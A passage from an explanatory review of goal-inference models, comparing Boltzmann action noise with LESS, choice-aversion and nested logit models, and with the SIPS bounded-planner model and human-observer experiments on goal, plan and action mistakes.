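In one case, some demonstrations stayed away from both objects, while two passed closer to the lower one. LESS assigned substantial probability to two explanations, that the person avoids both objects or that the person avoids only the upper one. The Boltzmann model assigned high probability to the first, because the two paths closer to the lower object lay in a denser region and so had little influence on the inference. The first explanation was correct, but if those two paths had been in the sparse region, the Boltzmann model would have assigned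 high probability to a wrong conclusion.

In the last test, 12 people guided a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug. They had to keep the mug close to a table, away from a laptop, or away from their own body. Nobody can list every path an arm could take, so the program compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. The test measured how much the inferred reward changed from one sample to another.

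On the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers than Boltzmann with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, and the two did not differ with 300 or 1,000. LESS had a similar advantage on the table task. On the task about the person's body, the models differed only with samples of 1,000. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, Boltzmann was more consistent. They suggest that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated its answer every time, which would make the answer consistent whether or not it was correct. The true rewards were unknown, so the test can't show which model was more accurate.

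### A bonus for having more options

In a single choice, duplicates distort only the predicted shares. Over several steps, they also change where the modelled person wants to go, because the soft value in the path model includes a bonus for having several good options. If a state has n identical options, each worth Q, its soft value is

V = (1/β) ln(n exp(βQ)) = Q + (ln n)/β

A state with n options gets the bonus of (ln n)/β even if all n options lead to the same outcome. Suppose a corridor leads to a single door in one direction and to three identical doors in the other, two steps further away. If the walker loses 0.5 points per step, the longer walk scores 1 point lower. But at β = 1 the three doors add a bonus of 1.10, so the model predicts that the walker takes the longer walk 52% of the time. With only one door at each end, it would predict 27%.

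Economists use the same model, called dynamic logit, for decisions that affect later choices. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) gives the example of a student who can either go to college and later choose between two jobs, or take one job now and keep it. If all the jobs are equally good and college is as pleasant as work, the student should be indifferent. With almost no discounting of the future, the model predicts that two in three students will go to college. It also predicts that people will prefer to decide early, because it adds a bonus for each act of choosing and discounting reduces the value of later bonuses.

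Whether the bonus makes sense depends on what the randomness represents. If each job has hidden attractions that the student will discover later, two jobs are better than one because they give two chances of a pleasant surprise. If the randomness represents slips, a second identical job brings no benefit, and adding a bad job only creates a chance of picking it by accident.

Fudenberg and Strzalecki therefore subtract a penalty for the number of options:

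V = (1/β)(ln Σ exp(βQ) − κ ln n)

The parameter κ measures choice aversion. At κ = 0 this is the ordinary soft value, and every extra option raises it. At κ = 1 a set of identical options is worth no more than one of them, and the person would rather remove any option that is worse than average. In principle, one could infer people's κ from their behaviour. A reader who would skip one issue of a magazine in five gains some flexibility by buying single issues, but the model predicts that, leaving price aside, this reader will probably subscribe if κ is above 0.32. However, Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no data on how common it is to prefer larger or smaller sets of options, or earlier or later decisions.

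### Ways to remove the bonus

Setting κ to 1 amounts to changing the model's base measure, the weight each option has before its value is counted. The soft value increases with entropy, and n options allow more entropy than one. If the model instead measures randomness relative to an even spread over the available options, choosing evenly among n identical doors adds nothing to the soft value. LESS also changes the base measure, by giving each path a starting weight of one over its density.

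The even spread changes the value of reaching a state but not the probabilities of the options within it, so a traveller who chooses between a car and two buses at a single junction still takes each a third of the time. LESS can correct this, but only if someone has decided which options are alike.

Knies, Lorca and Melo (2020), in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, applied the penalty to road networks. In their example, one road goes straight to the destination and has a travel cost of 2. Another has a cost of 1.9 and then splits into two short roads with a cost of 0.1 each. With κ = 1, the direct road's probability rises from one third to one half, and the other two routes get a quarter each. Knies and colleagues consider these probabilities more sensible because those two routes are almost the same.

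Action noise gives the same numbers in this kind of network, and Ziebart and colleagues criticised them as label bias. In their example, the two routes shared only half of their cost. The penalty depends only on the number of roads leaving a junction, so it is the same whether routes share half their length or nearly all of it. Closing a road can also change the probabilities of routes elsewhere. In one network with six routes, closing one road lowers the probability of three other routes by 8%, because the junction where that road began now has fewer exits and attracts more traffic.

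Knies and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records and found evidence of choice aversion. The model predicted routes about as well as competing models. However, routes that leave the same junction often overlap before reaching it, and this overlap alone could produce a positive κ even if drivers don't mind having to choose.

Nested models handle overlap by grouping similar options and reducing the randomness within each group. *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* (Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger, 2015) applies this to routes by giving each link its own noise scale μ. At β = 1, a junction with n identical continuations gets a bonus of μ ln n instead of ln n. In a three-route network like the one above, the direct road has probability 1/(1 + 2^μ), which is 0.33 at μ = 1, 0.41 at μ = 0.5, and approaches one half as μ approaches zero.

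They tested the model on 1,832 real trips in Borlänge, Sweden. It fitted the trips better than the ordinary path model and predicted trips left out of the fitting more accurately. Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013) had proposed a "link size" correction for overlap in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*. Adding this correction improved the results again, so nesting had not captured all of the overlap.

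Standard nested models also treat similarity as all or nothing. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) points out that two options are either in the same nest or not, and that the independence of irrelevant alternatives still holds within a nest. To address this for roads, *A perturbed utility route choice model* (2021) proposes a model in which how routes substitute for one another follows directly from the network.

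Action noise has no such bonus to begin with, because a second identical door doesn't improve the best continuation and so adds nothing to the value of reaching the room. For each of the four approaches at β = 1, the table shows how much a room's value changes when a second door is added beside a door worth 0 points. The second door is either identical to the first or a trapdoor worth −3.

| Model | Adding an identical door | Adding a trapdoor |
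|---|---|---|
| Path model (κ = 0) | +0.69 | +0.05 |
| Nested model with μ = 0.5 | +0.35 | +0.001 |
| Choice aversion with κ = 1 | 0 | −0.64 |
| Action noise | 0 | 0 |

In the path model, even a trapdoor makes a room slightly more attractive. Under action noise, the trapdoor has no effect on the room's value, as though people never took it by mistake. Someone who chose between the door and the trapdoor by the Boltzmann formula would fall through about one time in 21 and lose 0.14 points on average, a figure that none of the four models gives.

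Under action noise, the left path around the original obstacle also keeps its probability of 0.5 if the right-hand paths separate only after the first step. But if all four paths start with different actions, its probability falls to 0.25, as in the path model.

Gul and colleagues propose that splitting a choice into steps shouldn't change the probability of each outcome. Under their rule, one of four equally good outcomes has a probability of 0.25 whether the person chooses among all four at once or first decides whether to take that one and leaves the other three for later. Action noise gives 0.25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The path model gives the same probability as their rule here, but not when several routes lead to the same outcome, because it counts every route and their rule counts the outcome once. There is little evidence to settle the matter, since Gul and colleagues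 note that experiments on random choice over several steps are scarce and have documented few regularities.

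## A key used on the wrong door: plans that fail

In the cases so far, people could recover from every mistake. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied a puzzle in which one careless move can make the goal permanently unreachable. They wanted an observer to work out the goal even after such a move.

Small children can infer what someone wants from failed attempts to get it. MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* describes an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello in which a man carrying a stack of books bangs them against the doors of a closed cabinet several times. An 18-month-old who has been watching realizes that he wants to put the books inside, and walks over and opens the doors.

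### Two walks through a maze

In the Doors, Keys and Gems puzzle, an agent moves through a maze that contains locked doors, keys, and a red, a yellow and a blue gem. Each key can be used only once, to open one door. The agent wants one of the gems, and the observer has to infer which. The puzzle has about 100,000 states because each state includes the agent's position, the keys it holds and the doors it has opened.

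In one trajectory, the agent's goal is the blue gem, which lies beyond two doors. The agent picks up one key, ignores a second, unlocks the first door, and then turns back for the second key. Viewers at first thought the yellow gem was the more likely goal, but switched to the blue gem when the agent turned back.

In another trajectory, the agent again wants the blue gem. It picks up a key and walks past the door to the red gem. It needs two more keys to reach the blue gem, and both lie at the bottom of the maze. It ignores them and uses its only key on the first door in its way, after which it can't reach any of the gems. Its goal still seems clear, because it passed up the red gem and opened a door that brought it closer to the blue one.

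### Ten wrong steps in a row

Action noise explains even the first trajectory poorly, although nothing irreversible happens in it. Suppose each step loses 1 point, so that a wrong step is worth 2 points less than a right one. With two actions available and β = 1, the probability of a wrong step is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. Under this model, someone who wants the blue gem but walks ten steps towards a door without the key they will need has made ten of these mistakes in a row, which has a probability of about 6 in 10 billion.

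Suppose the same ten steps are the right way to the yellow gem. Someone who wants that gem takes all ten with probability 0.88¹⁰, or 0.28. After seeing all ten, an observer who started with even odds favours the yellow gem by e²⁰ to 1, or about 485 million to 1. When the person turns round, each step back divides these odds by e², or 7.4. The odds are even again only after ten steps back, when the person is back at the start.

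A single short-sighted plan explains all ten steps. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty people who want the blue gem set off without thinking about the second key. The ten steps have a probability of about 0.05 if the goal is the blue gem, so the observer favours the yellow gem by only 20 to 1. Suppose also that someone who wants the yellow gem would turn back at that point one time in a thousand, while someone who has just noticed the missing key would certainly turn back. The first step back then moves the odds to 50 to 1 in favour of the blue gem.

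Lowering β makes the detour less surprising but weakens all the other evidence. At β = 0.1, ten wrong steps in a row have a probability of about 1 in 3,000, but a step towards one gem and away from another then changes the odds between them by a factor of only 1.22. The model fails here because it assumes that people compute values correctly and that their errors are independent across steps. Someone who has overlooked a key violates both assumptions, so no value of β can represent their mistake.

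### What a dead end does to the true goal

A dead end is a state from which the person can no longer reach the goal. Its effect on the inference depends on how the model represents the person's desire for the goal.

Baker and colleagues give the agent a small penalty for every step until it reaches its goal, which makes the task a stochastic shortest-path problem. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) point out in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* that such problems assume the goal is reachable from every state. This rules out a plane that may crash if it flies into a storm, for example, so Kolobov and colleagues define three new classes of problem that allow dead ends. In their version of action noise, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead give the agent a reward of 1 for reaching the gem, and the reward loses a tenth of its value for every step it lies in the future.

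For example, a person with one key starts on square 0 of a small corridor and wants a gem on square 5. Locked doors on squares 2 and 4 block the way. In the other direction, two more keys are on square −3, behind a locked door on square −2. The person has to use their key on that door first to get enough keys for the other two.

Now the person has taken one step east and is standing in front of the first eastern door. Turning back leads to the gem in 12 steps, four to the keys and eight to the gem. Opening the door uses up the key and makes the gem unreachable. At β = 1, the probability of this fatal move depends on the reward:

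| Reward | Value of turning back | Value of opening the door | Probability of opening the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, without limit | −12 | −∞ | 0 |
| −1 per step, for at most 100 steps | −12 | −100 | about 10⁻³⁸ |
| −1 per step, discounted by 0.9 | −7.2 | −10 | 0.06 |
| Prize of 1, discounted by 0.9 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.43 |

With an undiscounted step cost, the observer concludes from one careless move that the person can't have wanted this gem. Boltzmann noise was supposed to prevent this, and changing β doesn't help, because the step costs in a dead end never stop. With the discounted prize, the person is almost as likely as not to make the worst move in the puzzle. A prize 12 steps away is worth only 0.28, so the person loses little by giving it up. Even at β = 5, the value Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for their detailed examples, the probability of that move is 0.20.

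The discounted prize causes a different problem after the dead end. Every action is now worth 0 to someone who wants the lost gem, so the model predicts that they will wander at random. If another gem is still within reach, any step towards it counts as evidence that they want that gem. If no gem is within reach, the model predicts the same random wandering under every goal, so the goals' probabilities stop changing.

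In the second trajectory, the action noise model rated the red gem the most likely goal when the agent used up its key, and the red gem stayed the most likely afterwards. It was ahead partly because it took less time to reach. If one gem is 5 steps away and another is 25 steps away in the same direction, then at β = 5 with the discounted prize, an agent that wants the nearer gem steps towards it with probability 0.64, and an agent that wants the farther gem does so with probability 0.52. The second probability is lower because the farther prize is already heavily discounted, so a delay reduces its value by less. Each step towards both gems therefore counts as evidence for the nearer one. A constant step cost doesn't have this effect, because the difference in value between stepping towards a gem and stepping away from it is 2 at any distance.

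Alanqary and colleagues later used a penalty of 1 per step. In one of their mazes, the inferred probability of the true goal gem fell as soon as the agent had locked itself out, and the probability of the only gem it could still reach rose. This is the wrong inference for a machine meant to help people. In MIT CSAIL's account, Tan Zhi-Xuan warns that AI systems might infer from our failures that "those goals weren't desired after all".

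### An agent that stops planning too early

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced the noisy actor with a planner that searches for a limited time, carries out the best partial plan it has found, and then searches again.

The limit on each search is a planning budget, the largest number of states the agent will examine. After each state, the agent thinks about giving up with probability 1 − q, and it stops once it has thought about this r times. The budget η then follows a negative binomial distribution. For r = 2 it is

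P(η) = (η + 1) q^η (1 − q)²

With the paper's usual value of q = 0.95, the average budget is 38 states and the most likely is 18 or 19. About one in ten budgets is below 10 states, and about one in 30 is above 100. With r = 1, the shortest searches would be the most likely. A higher r describes someone who usually makes some effort but seldom thinks for very long.

Within the budget, the agent uses a noisy version of A*, a standard search method. A* scores each state it could examine next by f = c + h. Here c is the cost of getting to the state, and h is a heuristic, a quick estimate of the distance from there to the goal. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest score. The noisy version picks a state at random:

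P(examine s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/γ)

where a higher γ makes the search more random. When the budget runs out, the agent's plan is to go to the state it examined last.

In the corridor, if the heuristic counts the squares to the gem and ignores doors, every square to the east scores 5 until the second door blocks the way. The first square to the west scores 7, because it is one step away and six squares from the gem, so the search explores east first. If it stops after three or four states, the last one is in or just beyond the first eastern doorway, and the agent goes there and uses up its key. The search has to examine about 20 states to find the full route through the western door. At r = 2 and q = 0.95, the budget is large enough for that about 70% of the time. With a budget between these two sizes, the plan may end to the east or the west.

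The agent follows its plan without replanning until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. One short search can therefore produce a long run of wrong steps, or one irreversible step. The agent may still plan well the next time.

Earlier models of short-sighted agents gave no value to anything beyond a fixed number of steps. In a puzzle where the only reward is a distant gem, such an agent would have no reason to go anywhere until the gem was within that range. The heuristic gives this agent a direction, but it doesn't account for locked doors, so it can also lead the agent into a trap.

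### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

To infer the goal exactly, the observer would have to sum over every combination of goal, budget and search that could have produced the observed steps, and there are far too many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate the sum with a particle filter called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). It keeps a limited number of guesses, called particles, and reweights them as evidence comes in. Each particle combines a possible goal with a possible plan.

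1. Draw a goal for each particle from the prior, and give all particles the same weight.
2. At each observed step, move every particle one step along its plan. If a particle's plan has run out, run the planner with a new random budget to extend it.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given where that particle expected the agent to be.
4. If a few particles now hold most of the weight, draw a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. Bad guesses tend to disappear and good ones to multiply.

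The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight that belongs to particles with that goal.

In the third step, a particle that is one square off keeps only a 3,000th of its weight relative to one that is right, because the observer allows for an error of about a quarter of a square in the agent's position. After an unexpected turn, there may be no good particles left. SIPS therefore has an optional step called rejuvenation, which proposes changes to the particles. One kind of change gives a particle a new goal, favoring goals near the agent's current position, and can bring back a goal that the filter had dropped. The other kind replans from roughly the point where the particle's path diverged from the observed one. The Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard acceptance test, determines which changes to keep so that the particles still represent the right distribution.

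SIPS can require little computation because the observer plans only as far ahead as the modelled agent does. Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers, told MIT CSAIL that to infer someone's goals, "you don't need to think further ahead than they do". With action noise, the observer needs the value of every action under every goal before interpreting the first step.

### Comparison with human observers

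Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a pilot study to test whether people interpret such trajectories the same way. It used ten trajectories from the gem puzzle, four optimal and six with a detour or a failure. Every six steps, observers rated how likely each gem was to be the goal. The correlation with the average human rating was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for action noise.

On the trajectory in which the agent turns back for a key, SIPS reached 0.99 and action noise 0.80. The action noise model still gave the yellow gem a high probability after the agent had turned back because it treats each step back as a small piece of evidence, as the ten-step calculation shows. On the trajectory that ends in failure, SIPS inferred that the goal was the blue gem when the agent turned towards the first door, and this inference did not change after the agent had used up its key.

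The study was small, with eight observers according to the paper's main text and five according to its supplement, all from MIT. The researchers designed the trajectories to show particular mistakes and used different heuristics for different examples. In the detailed comparisons, the agent's heuristic in the failed trajectory is distance through the maze, while in the other examples it is the number of rows and columns to the goal. The study supports the claim that people watching a failure think of it as a bad plan. Alanqary and colleagues tested this claim on more people.

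### Accuracy and speed

The paper also measures how often each method picks the right goal in four tasks: solving the gem puzzle, delivering a passenger by taxi, stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and carrying out a computer attack with 20 possible aims. The tasks range from 125 states for the taxi to about 10³⁰ for the attack.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested two versions of action noise, because most of these tasks have too many states to compute every action's value. The plain version updates the values of randomly chosen states, 250,000 times in the larger tasks. The oracle version gets all the test trajectories in advance and computes values only for the states on them. No real observer could do this, but the oracle version shows how well action noise does when computing the values isn't an obstacle.

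In each cell, the first figure is for SIPS, the second for plain action noise and the third for the oracle version.

| Task | Correct after a quarter of the steps | Correct after three quarters | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 53% / 33% / 42% | 67% / 92% / 86% | 2.6 / 0.16 / 0.12 |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | 74% / 33% / 44% | 74% / 33% / 80% | 0.86 / 154 / 7.0 |
| Lettered blocks | 78% / 42% / 73% | 91% / 56% / 96% | 4.2 / 64 / 2.1 |
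| Computer attack | 65% / 5% / 94% | 87% / 5% / 100% | 28 / 1,069 / 6.0 |

SIPS is far better than plain action noise in every task except the taxi task, which is small enough for plain action noise to compute all the values. In the gem puzzle and the computer attack, plain action noise does no better than guessing, but this is a failure of computation and is little evidence of whether action noise describes mistakes well. The oracle version is the fairer test, and after three quarters of the steps it picks the right goal more often than SIPS in all four tasks. SIPS is ahead early on in three of them, which matters for an assistant that has to help before the person has finished.

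SIPS does usually give the true goal a higher probability. After three quarters of the steps with the lettered blocks, that probability is 0.90, compared with 0.45 for the oracle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to where the models put the randomness, since a few steps can identify a whole plan. The scale of the rewards probably contributes too. They set both β and the prize to 1 in these tests, so an ordinary wrong step lowers the value by at most 0.19. With two actions available, such a step can change the odds between two goals by a factor of at most about 1.2.

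The supplement includes a stronger competitor, which comes from research on plan recognition. It penalises a goal according to how much longer the agent's route has become than the best route:

P(goal | steps so far) ∝ exp(−β × extra steps)

This method is close to the Boltzmann path model, and in the ten-step detour it gives exactly the same odds as action noise at β = 1. It also fails after a dead end, because it assumes that some route to every goal remains. In the failed trajectory, it assigned equal probabilities to all three gems, although it had previously ruled out the red one. Yet on the non-optimal test trajectories, it beat SIPS in all four tasks after three quarters of the steps, by 83% to 70% in the gem puzzle and by 100% to 80% in the computer attack. It took roughly three to twelve times as long per step.

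Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that most of these tasks allow no irreversible failures, so the scores don't show what SIPS is best at. That is fair, but the paper doesn't show that one version of SIPS is both fast and good at interpreting failures. The speed figures come from a version without rejuvenation and with 10 particles per goal, while the examples of detours and failures use rejuvenation and 30 particles per goal. According to the supplement, highly non-optimal and failed plans generally need rejuvenation, which is slower and hard to tune. The programs compared for speed also ran in different languages on different computers, so the number of states they examined in the gem puzzle, about 2,100 for SIPS and 250,000 for plain action noise, is a better measure of the reduction in computation than their run times.

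Later versions are much faster. Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement* (2024) reports speeds of 10 to 75 actions per second on a single processor. Zhi-Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, describes versions that handle hundreds of possible goals.

### When the observer has the wrong planner

The most serious objection to the accuracy results is that they are partly circular. The optimal test trajectories came from ordinary A* search, but the others came from the researchers' model of a limited planner, and SIPS inferred goals using that same model with the same settings. On NeurIPS's review page for *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (2020), one reviewer compared this to generating data from a mixture of bell curves, fitting such a mixture to the data, and concluding that no other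 model is needed. Another saw no reason to think that the planner resembles how people decide, and a third doubted that noisy A* is a sensible model of limited thinking.

In response, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on behaviour from other sources without changing its assumptions. They measured how often SIPS picked the right goal after three quarters of the steps.

| Source of the behaviour | Doors, Keys and Gems | Lettered blocks |
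|---|---|---|
| The planner that SIPS assumes | 73% | 87% |
| The same planner with an average budget of 8 states | 53% | 70% |
| A Boltzmann action noise agent | 58% | 82% |
| An optimal agent | 80% | 80% |
| Five people | 79% | 73% |

Guessing would give 33% and 20%, so SIPS remains useful even when its error model is misspecified. Some of the lower scores reflect behaviour that is hard to interpret under any assumption. For example, SIPS did badly on block-stacking agents with a very crude heuristic, even when it was set to assume that same heuristic. But a wrong assumption can also lower accuracy. In the gem puzzle, accuracy rose from 53% to 73% when SIPS was given the agents' true average budget of 8 states instead of overestimating how far they thought ahead.

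The row for people is the most relevant and the hardest to interpret. Five people at MIT each solved 15 gem puzzles and 15 block puzzles. According to the supplement, a sequence of actions was recorded once the person had achieved the goal, and people could abandon a task that had become impossible, so these data may contain no irreversible failures. Reviewers asked whether the people had made the kinds of mistake that the model describes or had played almost perfectly. The paper contains neither an answer nor a score for action noise on the same data. The experiment shows that SIPS can infer people's goals, but it can't show that limited planning describes their mistakes better than noise does.

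NeurIPS accepted the paper. In the decision summary, the area chair asked the researchers to acknowledge explicitly that their model may be misspecified and is difficult to estimate.

### Softmax inside the search

This agent still uses the Boltzmann formula. It chooses which state to examine according to exp(−f/γ), with 1/γ in place of β. If it has two states to choose from and one scores 1 point worse, it examines the worse one about once in 22,000 times at γ = 0.1, the usual setting, so the search is almost orderly. At γ = 0.5, it examines the worse state 12% of the time, the same rate as for a wrong step in the earlier calculation.

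The formula now applies to rough estimates instead of true values, and the planner makes its random draws while planning rather than at every step it takes.

More recently, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) returned to applying the Boltzmann formula to the choice of actions. Its model agent searches within a fixed budget, estimates how long the route to the goal would be after each action, and uses these estimates in the formula. If the search stops before it has discovered a second locked door, opening the first door seems to leave only a short route to the goal and gets a high probability. The model can therefore explain a fatal move without treating it as a slip. Each search also starts from the estimates of the previous one, so a misjudgement can last for several steps.

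They used this agent to study how observers come up with possible goals. One hundred people watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed the word being spelled, which could be any English word of three to eight letters. A model that kept only a few candidate words at a time matched people's guesses slightly better than one that considered every possible word, with an overlap of 0.33 to 0.36 compared with 0.31. Both models assumed the same agent, with β = 1 and a budget of 100, so the comparison doesn't test the error model.

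Other researchers have made similar compromises. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) also applies the Boltzmann formula to estimated costs. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) keeps the optimal costs but notes that the formula accounts only for "non-systematic deviations from optimality". In robotics, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) departs further from optimal planning by assuming limits both on how an agent chooses its subtasks and on how it plans the movements for each one.

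The 2020 planner also assumes a form of independence, because it draws a new budget for every search from a distribution that the researchers fix in advance. Errors within one plan are correlated, but seeing a person make two bad plans doesn't help the observer predict the third. SIPS therefore treats someone who never plans beyond the first door as someone who happened to draw a small budget every time.

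## Gems and misspelt words: how people tell apart mistakes of goal, plan and action

The small pilot study of the gem puzzle suggested that when people watch someone fail, they often blame a bad plan. Alanqary and colleagues, from the same group at MIT, tested this on more people and argued that a bad plan is only one of three kinds of mistake that observers recognise. They also argued that Boltzmann action noise covers only the simplest kind.

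Someone who wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks can go wrong in three ways. They may have the spelling "paer" in mind for a while, which is a mistake of goal. They may know the spelling but stack a block on top of one they will need next, which is a mistake of plan. Or they may pick up the right block and drop it in the wrong place, which is a mistake of action.

### How each mistake enters the model

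In the model, the agent starts with an intended goal, and at each step its current goal has a small probability of changing. When it changes, an agent with the right word in mind switches to a random rearrangement of the letters, and one with a wrong spelling in mind switches back to the right word. The observer tries to infer the intended goal, so a misspelt tower can still be evidence for the right word.

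This model of confusion is crude. At each step, an agent that knows the spelling is as likely to forget it as a confused agent is to remember it, so an agent that works for long enough is confused nearly half the time. If that probability is 0.05 per step, the agent has a 33% chance of having a misspelling in mind after ten steps and a 44% chance after twenty. The model also gives every rearrangement the same probability, so "paer" is no more likely than "rpea", although swapping two neighbouring letters seems the more natural mistake.

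Mistakes of plan come from the planner with a random budget that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues introduced earlier. Its heuristic again ignores locked doors in the gem puzzle. In the block task, it ignores that stacking one block on another puts the lower one out of reach.

An agent that makes mistakes of action usually takes the next step in its plan, but with a fixed probability it takes one of the other available actions instead, each equally likely. If the slip leads to a state its plan didn't cover, it plans again.

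These slips differ from Boltzmann noise, which makes serious errors rarer than minor ones. If the agent slips 6% of the time and has three other actions available, each of them has a probability of 0.02, whether it wastes one step or ruins the whole attempt. But when every wrong step loses the same number of points, the two kinds of noise look alike. For example, in a corridor where a wrong step loses 2 points, a slip rate of 12% gives the same behaviour as the Boltzmann formula at β = 1.

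### Removing one kind of mistake at a time

Alanqary and colleagues compared the full model with versions that each left out one kind of mistake, to find out which mistakes observers allow for. If people's judgments depend on the possibility of bad plans, a version that can't plan badly should match those judgments worse when people watch an agent follow a bad plan. The researchers also tested Boltzmann action noise, with a penalty of 1 point per step.

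A single trajectory often has several explanations, so the researchers designed each one to make a particular mistake the most natural explanation. For the gem puzzle, they made 16 animated trajectories. In some the agent behaved optimally, and in others it took a few false steps, had to go back for a key, or used up its keys and locked itself out permanently. Twenty people in the United States watched all 16, and the analysis included 18 of these viewers. The animation paused at chosen points, and viewers ticked the gem or gems they thought were the most likely goal. Gems are hard to confuse with one another, so the full model for this task included only mistakes of plan and action.

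The block task also had 16 trajectories, and the observers knew that the agent was spelling one of five words from top to bottom. Besides optimal behaviour, the trajectories included misspellings, blocks stacked on top of others that the agent would need later, and blocks that the agent dropped or picked up by mistake. Thirty-two people each watched ten trajectories, and the analysis included 27 of these people.

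| Trajectories | Gem puzzle | Block words |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | Full model fits best (r = 0.87) | Full model fits best (r = 0.86) |
| Confused goal | Not included | Full model fits best |
| Bad plan that the agent can undo | Full model fits best | Other models slightly ahead; action noise fits well |
| Bad plan with no way back | Full model fits best | Not included |
| Slip | Models with only action mistakes slightly ahead, including action noise | Other models slightly ahead |

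The researchers chose each model's settings to maximise its correlation with the same judgments they used to score it. In a workshop version of the paper, they did this separately for each trajectory, and the full model's correlations were 0.88 and 0.89. Action noise has one setting, β, while the full model has several, so some of the full model's lead may come from having more settings to adjust.

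The payment scheme also affects what the judgments mean. Participants received points in proportion to the probability they gave the true goal. A viewer who is 60% sure of the red gem and 40% sure of the yellow one expects 0.6 of the available points from ticking red alone and only 0.5 from ticking both. One person's answer is therefore a poor measure of their confidence, and the averages may mostly reflect how many people favoured each gem.

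### The gem out of reach

The models differ most clearly on a trajectory in which the agent wants the red gem. Two locked doors block its way, and it should first collect two more keys. Instead, it uses its key on the first door, walks up to the second and gets stuck.

Viewers recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they knew the agent would never reach it. The full model's inferences matched theirs, while those of the action-noise model shifted to the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

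The disagreement is about what a person who wants the red gem might do. Suppose that one such person in five overlooks the second door and opens the first. Someone who wants the yellow gem needs neither door and would open the first only by a slip, say one time in fifty. A person who wants the red gem is then ten times as likely to open the first door as one who wants the yellow gem.

The action-noise model assumes that nobody overlooks the second door, so opening the first is the least likely action for someone who wants the red gem. For someone who wants the yellow gem, it only wastes a little time. Under the model, opening the first door is therefore strong evidence against the red gem, even though the action makes sense only as an attempt to reach it.

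### What the fitted noise means

In the gem task, action noise matched people's judgments best at β = 0.125, which makes choices almost random. A false step again loses 2 points, so when there are two ways to go, its probability is 1/(1 + e^0.25), or 0.44.

Each step then gives very little evidence about the goal. A step towards one gem and away from another changes the odds between them by a factor of only 1.28. An observer who starts from even odds needs 12 such steps in a row to become 95% sure, compared with two at β = 1.

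Nobody watching these animations could have thought that the agent was as erratic as a β of 0.125 implies. In a corridor, a walker with that β would take about 80 steps on average to reach a gem ten squares away, and would walk straight there only about three times in a thousand.

The low β is better understood as a compromise. At β = 1, a ten-step detour favours the wrong gem by 485 million to 1, and no viewer would be that sure. At β = 0.125, the odds are only 12 to 1, but the model infers too little from the straight parts of a route. The fixed-goal model of Baker and colleagues needed a low β for a similar reason. Averaging the answers of people who disagree also produces middling probabilities, which may lower the fitted β further.

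Even this much noise can't explain the locked-out agent. Suppose the program counts a dead end as 100 lost steps and the best way to the gem takes 12, as in the earlier corridor with two locked doors. The values then differ by 88 points, so at β = 0.125 a person who wants the gem would choose the fatal door over turning back about once in 60,000 times.

### "Cwoer"

In one of the block trajectories, the agent means to spell "cower" but builds "cwoer", then takes the tower apart and corrects it. Viewers identified the word as soon as all five letters were in the tower and remained confident while the agent rebuilt it. The full model behaved similarly, but the action-noise model gave equal weight to "cower" and "power" until the agent put the last block in the right place.

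Action noise produces the tie between the two words because the misspelt tower is the same number of actions from each. The agent builds from the bottom, so it starts with R and E, which are right for both words, and then adds O, W and C. To spell "cower" from there, it has to lift off and put down three blocks, then pick up and stack three, which takes 12 actions. Spelling "power" also takes 12 if the P is lying free on the table.

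A person sees the letters of "cower" in the tower, which spells "cwoer". The full model can also infer "cower", because "cwoer" is a rearrangement of it and no rearrangement of "power" contains a C. The C is placed last, so the inference becomes clear only when the tower is complete.

The agent plans well here but for the wrong word, so no planning budget would help. The faulty assumption, which the earlier cases kept, is that the person pursues the same goal throughout. Baker and colleagues also let the goal change, but their agent switched to another real goal. Here the observer has to recognise that "cwoer" is a misspelling of another word.

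### Where action noise did as well or better

The results also contain good evidence for the simpler model. On the gem trajectories with slips, action noise and the copy of the full model without bad plans both matched people slightly better than the full model did. This makes sense, because action noise describes slips. In a model that also allows for bad plans, every false step could instead come from a bad plan, which was the wrong explanation on these trajectories.

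The researchers had expected action noise to do badly on bad plans in the block task, but it correlated highly with people's judgments. They suggest that the plans went wrong too briefly to affect the result, since the agent had to undo only one or two actions. At β = 1, two wrong actions in a row have a probability of about 1 in 70, which an observer can easily attribute to bad luck.

The copy without slips also did worst of all the models on the block trajectories. In that task, observers' judgments depended more on the possibility of slips than on the possibility of bad plans. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* also hints that people allow for slips. Its participants could pay to watch another player who knew where to find a hidden object, and on average they watched slightly longer than the paper's model did. The researchers suggest that people waited a step or two in case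 the other player's latest move had been a mistake.

The error from modelling mistakes as action noise therefore depends, in practice, on how long real mistakes last and how often they are irreversible. The two experiments provide no estimate of either, because the researchers chose how many mistakes of each kind to include and how long to make them. The results show that observers can distinguish a confused goal, a bad plan and a slip, but not how common each is.

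### Mistakes that nobody designed

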